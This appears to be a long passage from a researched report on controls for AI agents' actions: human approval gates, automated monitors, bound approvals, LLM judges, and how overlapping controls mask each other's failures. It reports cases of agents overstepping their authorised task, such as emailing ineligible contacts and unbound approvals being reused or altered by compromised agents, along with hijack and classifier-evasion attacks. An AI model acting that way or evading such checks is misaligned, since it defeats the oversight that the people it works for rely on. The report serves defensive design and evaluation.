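Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. It is unclear whether arranging those facts around the consequence also reduced unsafe approvals. The adjusted difference from the log was −7.9 points, but the 95% interval (−19.7 to 3.8) includes zero. For legitimate requests, the difference was −1.7 points (−10.9 to 7.5). With the arranged facts, reviewers decided about five seconds faster than with the log and answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly.

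The consequence statement did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests when shown the log and 7 of 30 when shown the statement. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed to convey a consequence that passes through several files, and suggest showing the chain step by step. The numbers are small, but the interface should have helped most with this kind of violation.

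Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the results understate how many false blocks and how much review time the better interfaces would add in an office for each unsafe call they stop. Suppose 10 calls in 1,000 are unsafe and the rates in the table stay the same. Moving from the short description to the consequence view would then stop about three more unsafe calls, add about 58 false blocks and take reviewers nearly five more hours. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, since people who rarely meet a violation stop looking for one. Stopping three frauds may well justify 58 phone calls when the agent is making payments, but the same tradeoff usually isn't worthwhile for ordinary file edits.

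The experiment also assumed that the statements shown to reviewers were correct. In practice, software has to work them out, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this. It records which files the agent made from which others, much like the running record that Kaptein and colleagues proposed but did not test. The monitor detected 107 of 120 prepared violations and raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. It detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps.

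When the monitor blocked calls without a reviewer, the number of attacked runs with unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100 of 120. The human reviewers judged different cases, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a company that can track its files this way has little reason to rely on people for the clear cases. The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent did, however. When part of the record was missing, a gate that blocked every uncertain case let the agent complete only 76.7% of legitimate runs.

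### Approving one exact effect

Reviewing an action also doesn't help if the agent executes a different one. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had approved an action expecting the agent to do one thing, then watched it do another.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. European payment law already has a rule like the second condition. The code a customer uses to confirm an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

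Their gateway meets both conditions in five steps:

1. It turns the proposed call into a standard description that includes every argument.
2. It computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes.
3. It draws the approval card from the description and puts the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted.
4. The reviewer's phone signs the fingerprint.
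5. The gateway runs the stored call, once.

With H for the function that computes the fingerprint, a call may run only if

H(call to be executed) = H(call on the approved card)

and the approval is unused and hasn't expired. Binding of this kind is stricter than an approval that names only a tool or a session. In simulations, an unbound approval always let a compromised agent change the arguments after the reviewer had agreed, use the same approval twice or extend it to a new recipient. With the gateway, none of this worked. The result follows from the design, but existing software often lacks the design. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and could measure binding in eight. In four of the eight, the action that ran could differ from the one the reviewer had approved.

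Matching the arguments isn't always enough, because the records can change while a request waits. Suppose the finance manager approves the payment of invoice 2291 at nine, a colleague pays it by hand at ten, and the agent's call runs at eleven. The call matches the one she approved, but the supplier is paid twice. The gate should run its state rules again immediately before the call, however recent the approval is. Kodathala and colleagues mention one system, AID-Guard, that repeats the check this way.

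Binding itself seems to interfere little with legitimate work. On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, the gateway caused no false blocks and sent an average of 0.75 prompts per task. But the approvers were programs, so the test didn't measure how many legitimate requests a person would turn down.

The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer, but none of the simulated attacks took over that computer's display, the kind of attack the phone is meant to protect against.

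### Language models as approvers

If people approve most of what they see, a company may prefer to have a model review requests instead. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models from nine vendors on 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones. Each model saw the request either in the agent's own words or on the gateway's card.

| | Agent's description | Gateway's card |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 30% | 98% |
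| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

In one case, the agent sent the report the user had asked for but added a recipient nobody had mentioned. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description, which omitted the extra recipient, and all 15 refused it when they read the card, which listed both recipients. For models, then, whether they read the card or the description matters far more than which model is used. The least successful model with the card caught 90% of malicious requests, while the most successful with the description caught 52%.

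The 16% rate of wrongful refusals is partly an accident of the test, which used placeholder text for the contents of messages. Reviewers objected to the placeholder in 88 of the 103 wrongful refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The result is still a useful warning, because a card that shows more gives a reviewer more to object to.

Anthropic tested the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code's auto mode on the same dangerous commands it had shown the 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have let through. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic between the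 two tests, so the miss rate on new ones could be higher.

Two other results favour the classifier, but only weakly. None of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions succeeded while the classifier was on. But only 0.09% succeeded without any permission checks, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

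A model can also screen calls and leave the final decision to a person, as in Yan's second group. There the model flagged all seven excess actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. People then approved 46% of the excess actions it had flagged. Automatically refusing every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also the three necessary actions and the welcome call to the airport. Letting people overrule the model makes more sense when a wrong approval would do little harm, as with a lounge pass, than when it could do a lot, as with a bank transfer.

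### Fewer prompts and unseen calls

Users are already reducing the number of prompts, often drastically. Users tired of prompts can run the agent in a sandbox or switch off all permission prompts, though Anthropic calls switching them off unsafe in most situations. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules are broad enough to cover nearly any command, for instance by allowing any Python code.

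Every prompt that disappears can take a bad call with it. With *a₁* and *r₁* for the present arrangement and *a₂* and *r₂* for one with fewer prompts, the change improves protection only if

a₂ × r₂ > a₁ × r₁

Anthropic's testers had a refusal rate of 17% early on and 5% after many prompts. If fewer prompts keep a reviewer's rate at 17%, she will catch more bad calls overall as long as more than 5/17, or 29%, of the bad calls that used to reach her still do. But in Yan's study, people with 10 prompts refused no more than people with 18, and in that case letting bad calls skip the reviewer only reduces the number caught. By the formula, cutting prompts helps mainly in long sessions, and even there a reviewer with a 17% refusal rate misses most of the bad calls she sees.

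Kodathala and colleagues simulated the same trade-off with approvers who become more likely to approve after each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when no calls required approval and in 35% when every call did. When only amounts and new payees required approval, the rate was 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from calls that went through without review. The simulation used an assumed rate of approver fatigue, and different assumptions changed which policy performed best.

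A scoped grant is a more careful way to reduce prompts. It is a lasting permission for a limited set of calls, such as emails to one recipient with attachments from one folder. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) compared such grants with the usual "Always Allow" button, which covers everything a tool can do. The paper's program, ConLeash, offers several limits to choose from and asks again when a call exceeds the chosen one. In a study with 16 participants, people chose lasting scoped permissions 3.5 times as often as lasting whole-tool permissions, and 15 preferred ConLeash. In 50 recorded agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond a permission.

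Li and colleagues' results show that people will use scoped grants and that software can enforce them fairly well, but they are weaker evidence that people choose safe limits. The choice of limits matters because one decision to grant permission applies to many calls. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, each grant fixed the recipient. When a reasonably attentive approver used grants, the success rate of attempts to send something to a new recipient fell from 20% to zero. The rate rose from 30% to 70% for an approver who often agreed without reading, because a careless grant also approved the calls that followed.

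For files, a company can postpone the decision instead. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them all at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. In 11 other tasks, a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still discard it at the final review. That review doesn't protect users who accept the changes without reading them.

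Postponing review works only for actions the software can undo. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads a protected file, because the agent can't be made to forget a password it has read. A payment or an email to a supplier also needs approval in advance. The finance manager would probably use her attention best by giving the office agent standing approval to pay small invoices from known suppliers, up to a monthly cap, and having it ask her about every new payee or changed bank account. She would then see a few requests a week rather than dozens a day, each showing the payee, the amount and the invoice.

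## How can overlapping rules hide a missing control?

The finance manager can refuse a bad payment only if the gate sends it to her. Suppose a software update accidentally switches off the approval requirement for the office agent's payments. The company will probably rely on its next test to reveal the fault, but the result can be the same as before if the phrase rule stops the same test calls. Masking occurs when one rule hides the loss of another from a test by stopping the calls that the other rule should have stopped.

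### One hundred bad calls

The company tests the office agent's controls with 100 bad calls. Sixty are payments with "wire transfer" in the memo, ten are emails that tell the bank to make a wire transfer, and 30 delete files. If the finance manager refuses every bad payment she sees, the approval requirement stops the 60 payments. The phrase rule stops 70 calls, the same 60 payments plus the ten emails. Neither control covers the deletions.

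A single-removal test switches off one control and leaves the others on. If Sᵢ is the set of bad test calls that rule *i* stops, the number of additional calls that get through without rule *i* is

|Sᵢ \ (all calls that the other rules stop)|

A rule's unique coverage is the number of calls that only that rule stops. It is ten for the phrase rule, because nothing else stops the emails, and zero for the approval requirement. Switching off the approval requirement alone therefore doesn't change the test results, but switching off both controls lets through all 70 calls.

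Whoever wrote the test calls probably had the phrase rule in mind, but in real use the agent usually writes memos such as "Invoice 2291". Suppose it proposes another 100 bad calls there, again including 60 payments. The phrase rule now stops only ten calls, all of them payments.

| Controls working | Bad calls stopped in the test | Bad calls stopped in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 60 |
| Phrase rule only | 70 | 10 |
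| Approval requirement only | 60 | 60 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Without the approval requirement, the system stops just as many calls in the test but 50 fewer in real use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the result of removing a component applies only to the configuration in which it was removed. In this example, the result also applies only to the test calls.

The test can't show whether the approval requirement ever worked. The gate stops 70 calls with the requirement switched on and 70 with it switched off, whether the requirement works perfectly or has been broken from the first day.

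### Dividing the credit between rules

A rule's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is its average contribution over all the orders in which the company could add the rules. If the company adds the approval requirement first, it stops 60 calls and the phrase rule stops another 10. In the opposite order, the phrase rule stops all 70 and the approval requirement adds none. The averages are 30 for the approval requirement and 40 for the phrase rule, which add up to the 70 calls stopped.

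For rules that simply stop calls, there is a shortcut. Each stopped call is worth one point, which all the rules that stop it share equally:

φᵢ = sum over the calls in Sᵢ of 1 / (number of rules that stop the call)

The 60 shared payments give each control 30 points, and the ten emails give the phrase rule another ten.

The Shapley value distinguishes a masked rule from a broken one, since a broken approval requirement would score zero instead of 30. But the value depends on the test calls. In real use, the approval requirement would score 55 and the phrase rule 5, so the test ranks the two controls in the wrong order. The value also doesn't predict the damage from a particular fault, because losing the approval requirement would let through either zero or 50 more calls, not 30.

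Measuring it by switching rules on and off quickly becomes impractical, because *n* rules have 2ⁿ combinations. Two rules need four test runs, but the 45 rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote would need about 35 trillion. The shortcut avoids this if the gate records every rule that each call breaks, but it doesn't account for the different calls a live agent may propose after a refusal.

### Three protections for one mailing list

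No published study appears to have tested removing an approval requirement and a phrase rule both separately and together. But experiments on other combinations of controls show that one control can hide the absence of another.

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a small asset manager in Hong Kong. Its agent had to email quarterly results only to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main version of the data, only 14 of the 415 contacts qualified. A simulated manager complained six times that the number of recipients was too low, but never gave permission to ignore a condition. When the prompt described the agent only as helping with client communications, the agent emailed ineligible contacts in 13 of 15 runs, and in one run it reached 220 people.

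Voroshilov added three protections:

- a statement of the authorised task, which the agent sees on every turn;
- a limit in the contact search tool, which refuses searches for people who don't qualify;
- a gate that checks each email before the agent sends it.

The framework also includes a log, which doesn't change what the agent does.

| Protections in place | Runs with too wide a search | Emails the gate refused | Runs with unlawful emails |
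|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | No gate | 13 of 15 |
| Statement, search limit and gate | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Statement and gate | 11 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Gate only | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 per run | 0 of 15 |

Removing the search limit, or both the search limit and the statement, doesn't change the last column. It changes only when all three protections are removed. Even removing controls in pairs can therefore miss masking. If *k* rules each stop the same calls, the result stays the same until all *k* are off.

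The gate is the clearest case. It never refused an email in the row with all the protections on or in the row with the statement and the gate, so it could have been faulty without affecting the results in either. Only the last row shows that the gate works.

Voroshilov concludes that each protection is sufficient alone, but the table supports this directly only for the gate. The search limit never ran without the statement, and the statement never ran without the gate. The gate had nothing to refuse in the row that combined it with the statement, which is fairly good indirect evidence that the statement was sufficient. But in a separate experiment, a prompt that stated the conditions once, with no other protection, still led to unlawful emails in 4 of 15 runs under the same six complaints. With only 15 clean runs in each protected row, the true rate of unlawful emails in any of those rows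 could also be as high as 18%.

The missing protections do show up in the other columns. In 11 runs without the search limit, the agent compiled lists of people it had no right to contact. When the statement was missing too, the agent kept trying to email them, took 38 to 51 steps instead of 19 to 25, and in two runs emailed nobody. A company that counted only unlawful emails would have missed all of this.

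Counting errors can also mislead. An early version of Voroshilov's analysis counted emails as sent when the gate had blocked them, which reversed the result of the comparison.

### An assistant in a power-grid control room

An approval requirement is easy to test when nothing else covers the same calls. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for the operators of the Greek transmission grid. The model can choose from a list of nine allowed tools, three of which need an operator's approval. One simulates the loss of a power line, and two start forecasts. When the researchers switched off the approval requirement, all 45 requests for these three tools ran without authorisation. The other controls were still working but didn't stop the requests, presumably because the tools were on the allowed list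 and the arguments were valid.

The list of approved tools was harder to test. With the list switched off, nine attempts to use an unlisted tool reached the execution stage, but all failed because no tool of that name existed. If the test had counted only completed calls, the list would have appeared to make no difference. Mylonas and colleagues therefore added a harmless tool that existed but was not on the list. The system blocked it with the list on and ran it with the list off. Even without a second rule, then, a missing control can go unnoticed because the tools it should block don't exist, until somebody installs one of them.

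Their most useful experiment on overlap switches off two controls, separately and together. These controls protect the numbers in the assistant's answers rather than its tool calls, but the same logic applies. The first, a summary step, reduces raw results to a short list of numbered facts before the model sees them. The second, an answer check, withholds any answer where the model wrote a number itself instead of pointing to a fact on the list. The operator then sees an automatic summary.

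| Summary step | Answer check | Drafts with unsupported numbers | Answers shown with unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 of 132 | 0 of 132 |
| Off | On | 9 of 132 | 0 of 132 |
| On | Off | 1 of 132 | 1 of 132 |
| Off | Off | 9 of 132 | 9 of 132 |

Switching off the summary step alone lets through no unsupported answers, and switching off the answer check alone lets through one. Switching off both lets through nine, although the separate results add up to only one. The Shapley values are four for the summary step and five for the answer check, which describe their contributions much better than zero and one.

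The counts are small, and the 132 runs are 44 tasks repeated three times at a setting that makes the model give nearly the same answer each time, so the nine answers may come from only a few tasks. But the pattern follows from how the controls work, because the summary step makes bad drafts rarer and the answer check catches those that remain.

As in the mailing-list experiment, the loss of the first control showed up in other results. Without the summary step, the answer check withheld 60 answers instead of two, because the model wrote its own numbers much more often. Those numbers were usually correct. Successful runs also fell from 119 to 113.

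Even switching off both controls probably understates the whole system's effect. When the researchers removed every control and let the model write its numbers freely, 94 of 186 runs on a somewhat broader set of tasks gave the operator unsupported numbers. That is about half, compared with 7% when only the two controls were off. Part of the difference may come from the new prompt's instruction to answer directly.

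### A robot with little overlap

Removing a single control can also have a large effect. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and had it attempt unauthorised actions, such as entering a forbidden zone or handling a restricted object. They then removed one check at a time.

| Check removed | Unauthorised actions intercepted |
|---|---|
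| None | 97.2% |
| Admission, which decides whether the robot may use a skill at all | 50.9% |
| Policy guard, which checks the particular use against current limits | 56.7% |
| Human approval for risky actions | 79.3% |

Each of these checks evidently stopped many actions that the others missed. In a separate test of the approval mechanism, the system blocked every unapproved risky request when human approval was required and none when it was not. The approvals were random signals, so the test does not measure how well a person would decide.

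The three losses are too large to be unique coverage. They add up to 104.7 percentage points (46.3, 40.5 and 17.9), but the full system intercepted only 97.2% of the actions, and calls that only one control stops can't outnumber all the calls stopped. Chance may explain the excess, since the trials were random and the results varied by several points between batches. The controls may also depend on each other. The policy guard can pass a request to a person, so removing the guard might also disable some approvals. In that case, removing one control would exaggerate its own contribution instead of hiding it.

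Qin and colleagues did not remove the checks in pairs, but one of their comparison systems has two passes that almost completely overlap. It runs the admission and policy checks, then repeats them with stricter limits on force and speed. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, the same share as a system without the second pass. Masking explains part of the lack of improvement, because the second pass mostly repeated the first. But the unauthorised actions in the test involved permissions, zones and objects, so the stricter force and speed limits had little opportunity to block more of them.

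### Tests without the relevant calls

A rule can seem useless because the test contains nothing for it to stop. In a single-removal test, this looks the same as masking, but no other rule is blocking calls in that rule's place.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested a gate on 12 scenarios with a single tool call and eight with several steps. The gate's composition rules check for steps that are harmless separately but unsafe in sequence, such as reading a company's database and then updating a project on an outside service. Without these rules, a version of the gate written in ordinary code still classified all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but it allowed four unsafe multi-step workflows, which lowered its score on the multi-step scenarios from eight out of eight to four.

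A company that tested only single calls would have seen 12 out of 12 both times and might have deleted the composition rules. Removing more rules at once would not have corrected this mistake, because the test contained no unsafe sequences. In masking, by contrast, the test includes the relevant calls, but other rules stop them. When only the approval requirement is on, it stops 60 of the office agent's calls in the original test, but it would stop none in a test made up entirely of emails.

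Ravindran and Deochake also tested a version with still fewer rules, which no longer carried a block over from one step to the rest of the workflow. It allowed six unsafe workflows, two more than the previous version. In these two cases, the rules removed in this version may have been covering for the missing composition rules, or they may have been the only rules that ever blocked the workflows. The researchers didn't test removing these rules alone, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The scenarios are also few, and the researchers designed them together with the rules, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would meet such a sequence.

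Measuring only task completion can also hide a missing control. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), removing a layer that approves an agent's code left task completion unchanged at 80%, but the agent complied with policy less often. Without the layer, the agent could still finish a task by taking a forbidden action.

### The airline gates, removed one at a time

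Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all the improvement from their airline gates to the cancellation gate, but success hardly fell when they removed that gate, so their removal results are harder to interpret.

| Gate removed | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | −2 |
| Read before write | +3 |
| Baggage | +3 |
| Basic economy | +6 |
| Passenger count | +4 |

The changes have no stated units or error margins. They are also for a set of five gates, while the headline gain of 12.4 percentage points is for four. Masking is one of at least three possible explanations for the changes.

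The first is whether the −2 means percentage points, which would be five of 250 runs, or two runs, which would be less than one percentage point. Both are far below the 31 additional successes in the main experiment, so the units don't resolve the discrepancy.

Overlap with another gate probably explains little. The baggage, basic economy and passenger-count gates cover different changes. The read-before-write gate applies to cancellations, but it would refuse a forbidden one only if the agent had not yet read the booking. The agent could then read the booking and try again, and without the cancellation gate the second attempt would go through.

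Noise is a much better explanation for most of the column. In the main experiment, success rose by 5.0 points even on tasks where no gate fired. If each removal was tested on 250 runs, its error margin would be about nine points either way, so none of the five changes is clearly different from zero. The passenger-count gate refused nine calls, all correctly, so removing it should not help. But if +4 means percentage points, removing it added ten successful runs out of 250, more than the number of calls it had refused.

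However, if the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the 12.4-point gain, removing it should have lowered success by about that much. A measured loss of two points would then be unlikely, even with a nine-point margin of error. Removing the basic economy gate from the set of five leaves the four gates of the main experiment. If the column is in percentage points and the success rate with those four gates was again 42.0%, then the rate with all five was about 36%. Removing only the cancellation gate from the five would leave a rate of about 34%, still above the 29.6% without any gates.

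The main evidence for the cancellation gate is the audit, which found all 161 of its refusals correct. But the agent can still fail a task after a correct refusal, as it did on task 39. The gate clearly made the difference on task 48, where the customer lies about the booking. One task in 50 is worth two percentage points, so losing task 48 alone could explain the −2 in the removal column. The gate is therefore good, but its share of the total gain is unknown, and the removal column neither demonstrates masking nor rules it out.

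### Logs that record one rule per call

If the gate stops at the first refusal and records only the rule that caused it, the gate's log can hide the same missing control that the test does.

The 100 bad calls from the office agent's test produce these entries:

| State of the approval requirement | Log if the phrase rule comes first | Log if the approval requirement comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Phrase rule 70, approval 0 | Approval 60, phrase rule 10 |
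| Broken | Phrase rule 70, approval 0 | Approval 0, phrase rule 70 |

The gate stops the same 70 calls whichever rule comes first and whether or not the approval requirement is working. If the phrase rule comes first, the log doesn't change when the approval requirement breaks. The approval requirement also appears idle while it is working, so somebody tidying up the rules might delete it. If the approval requirement comes first, its count falls from 60 to zero when it breaks, which makes the fault obvious.

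The airline gates also stop at the first refusal, so the 161 refusals by the cancellation gate and the 90 by the read-before-write gate may partly reflect the order in which the gates run. A forbidden cancellation of an unread booking breaks both rules, but the refusal is counted only for the gate that runs first. Similarly, in CUGA, the system that Shlomov and colleagues describe, a log of applied approval policies would show only the matching policy with the highest priority.

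Sankar and colleagues' gate returns every rule that a refused call breaks, and their results suggest that overlap is common. On τ²-bench, the gate stopped 572 calls for lack of authority. In 338 the customer had not confirmed the change, and in 268 the agent was acting on something that didn't belong to the customer. These add up to 606, so at least 34 calls had both faults. On DTap, the benchmark of attacks on agents, 60% of the stopped calls lacked authority and 58% were invalid in form, so at least 18% failed both ways. A log that recorded one rule per call would have shown only one fault for each of these calls.

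Developers can also read unique coverage directly from a complete log. Two of the Lean rules are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and Sankar and colleagues could report that 164 calls were stopped only by these two. A developer who wanted to drop both rules would know, without rerunning the test, that the gate would no longer stop those 164 calls.

Even this record covers only calls that reach the gate. In Voroshilov's simulation, stating the authorised task kept the agent from proposing any unlawful emails, so the gate had nothing to refuse or record. The log of zeros was correct, but a disconnected gate would have produced the same log.

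### Redundancy as protection and as concealment

Voroshilov sees the overlap between the three protections as their main strength, because the firm has "no single point of failure". If somebody forgets to state the authorised task, the gate still stops the emails. This is a sensible reason to have more than one control, especially for irreversible actions such as payments.

Researchers who study industrial accidents have long warned that redundancy can hide faults. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a "fallacy of defence in depth", in which a plant with several layers of protection keeps running normally after one layer fails, so its staff get no signal that anything is wrong. The psychologist James Reason used the term "latent failures" for faults, such as mistakes in design or maintenance, that have no visible effect until they combine with something else to cause an accident.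 The broken approval requirement behind a working phrase rule is a latent failure in this sense.

Both views can be correct, depending on whether somebody notices the first fault. Suppose two controls stop exactly the same calls, and each has a 2% chance of breaking in any month. If the company notices and repairs every fault by the end of the month, the calls are unprotected only if both controls break in the same month. Over two years, the chance of this is

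1 − (1 − 0.02²)²⁴ ≈ 1%

If nobody notices a broken control as long as the other still works, the chance that both are broken by the end of the two years is

(1 − 0.98²⁴)² ≈ 15%

The second control still helps if nobody notices the first fault, since a single control would have a 38% chance of breaking over the same period. But most of the protection the company expects from having two controls depends on finding that first fault.

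The calculation also assumes that the controls fail independently. Voroshilov's search limit and gate presumably both rely on the firm's contact records, so one wrong consent entry could defeat both. The office agent's approval requirement and phrase rule are unlikely to fail for the same reason, because the first checks the tool's name and the second checks the text. But the phrase rule covers only payments that contain its phrases, so the approval requirement is the only control on a payment marked "Invoice 2291".

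## How much does each additional gate add?

A second gate adds only the bad calls it catches that the first gate misses. Two gates can both work as designed and still let the same bad call through, so it matters which calls the second gate catches as well as how many.

### The multiplication argument

The usual case for stacking gates rests on multiplication. If a gate misses 10% of bad calls and a company adds another that also misses 10%, the new gate should catch nine tenths of the calls that get past the old one, which leaves 1%. A third such gate would leave 0.1%. For gates with miss rates p₁ to pₙ,

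joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where the joint miss rate is the share of calls needing a stop that every gate in the stack lets through.

This formula assumes that the gates' misses are independent, so that a call the first gate missed is no more likely than any other to get past the second. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which deals with stacked defences against attempts to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, gives the exact formula for two layers:

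joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. The second layer adds nothing only when ρ is 1.

### Four judges and 174 patterns

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint miss rates on 1,119 written examples of agent actions, each with a label of allow, warn or block. The actions come from three sets:

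- a tuning set of 300, which the developers of the rules used while writing them;
- a general set of 630, which the same project team wrote later;
- a cloud set of 189, about cloud accounts, databases, software packages and similar matters.

The labels call for a block on 560 of the actions, and these are the ones on which a gate can miss.

One gate is a layer of 174 phrase rules. The other four are LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every gate judged every action, even those another gate would have stopped, so masking could not affect the counts.

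| Pair of gates | Missed alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus alone missed 59 bad actions. Adding Haiku cuts that to 29, while adding the rules instead cuts it to 7, even though the rules alone miss more than Haiku alone. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges and close to zero between the rules and Opus.

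### Converting a joint miss rate into layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the gates' own miss rates, which for two gates is √(p₁p₂). The result is the number of independent gates, each with miss rate g, that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed.

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and

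n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.06

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, and

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32

Using these two judges gives about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones. Pairs of judges ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 independent layers, and the rules paired with one judge ranged from 1.80 to 2.13.

Using a second judge from another company doesn't seem to help much. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets. Pairing it with the other judges gave between 1.31 and 1.43 layers, while pairing it with the rules gave 1.84.

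The measure has two weaknesses. First, its minimum depends on the gates' miss rates and rises above 1 when those rates differ. Yang also tried a blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of bad actions. Pairs of this blocklist and a judge would score at least 1.83 even if their misses overlapped completely, so their actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 show very little about how much the misses overlap. Second, the measure doesn't reflect how good the gates are. Two gates that each miss half of all bad calls, independently of each other, score a perfect 2 and still let a quarter of those calls through.

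Gates that err independently block more legitimate calls than gates whose false alarms overlap, because a call must pass every gate. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, six of them on the same actions. Together they would stop 28 actions (11.4%), compared with 34 if none of their false alarms overlapped.

### Calls that a gate passes to a person

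The gates in this test could also return "review", which passes the action to a person. The figures so far count that as a catch. Yang repeated every analysis with a strict count, in which a review is a miss because nothing has stopped the action yet. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 bad actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules, so its results depend heavily on the choice. Five conclusions changed:

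| Measurement | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with another judge's | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Bad actions it adds to the three Claude judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons on the general set in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

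Counting reviews as catches makes GPT-5.5 look like by far the best judge. By the strict count, it is only slightly better than Opus.

Neither count is right for a company whose reviewers catch some bad calls and approve others. If reviewers refuse a share *r* of the bad actions they receive, GPT-5.5's real miss rate is

(8 + 47 × (1 − r)) / 560

because it let eight bad actions through without asking anybody. With the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's paid testers, this gives 8.7%, close to the strict figure. A much more careful reviewer who refused 60% would bring it down to 4.8%. Yang had no human reviewers in the test and reports both counts. For a company that hasn't measured its own reviewers, the strict count is the safer one to plan with.

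### A better gate that adds nothing

A gate's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds. To measure this directly, Yang took each possible group of three judges, found the bad actions that all three had missed, and counted how many of these another gate caught. By the strict count, the four groups missed 98 bad actions in total, counting an action once for each group that missed it.

| Gate added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Caught, of the 98 |
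|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The same rules plus a cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| The blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and a fourth judge have nearly the same miss rate, but the rules catch about four times as many of the actions that the first three judges miss.

The cloud pack, a set of extra rules for cloud services, cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the rest of the stack had missed. On the cloud set, all four judges had already caught every bad action that the pack newly caught. The pack would help a company that relies on rules alone, but at least on these actions, it would only give a company with three judges more rules to maintain. This result comes from one pack with fewer than 20 new catches, so other packs may well catch actions that the judges miss.

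The four judges together missed 19 of the 560 bad actions by the strict count, or 3.4%. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives 0.03%, or less than one action, which is about a hundred times too low. Adding the rules reduced the misses to two.

But rules add much less where no suitable ones have been written. They missed about 6% of bad actions in the tuning and general sets, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the cloud set, which the default rules don't target. In the cloud set, rules plus a judge beat two judges in none of 12 comparisons, or in one by the strict count. Missing different calls from the judge helps little when the rules miss about half of the bad actions.

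### Why judges miss the same calls

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions, so that one version would work correctly where another failed. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 versions of a program on a million test cases each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions deciding by majority were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some groups were worse than some single versions.

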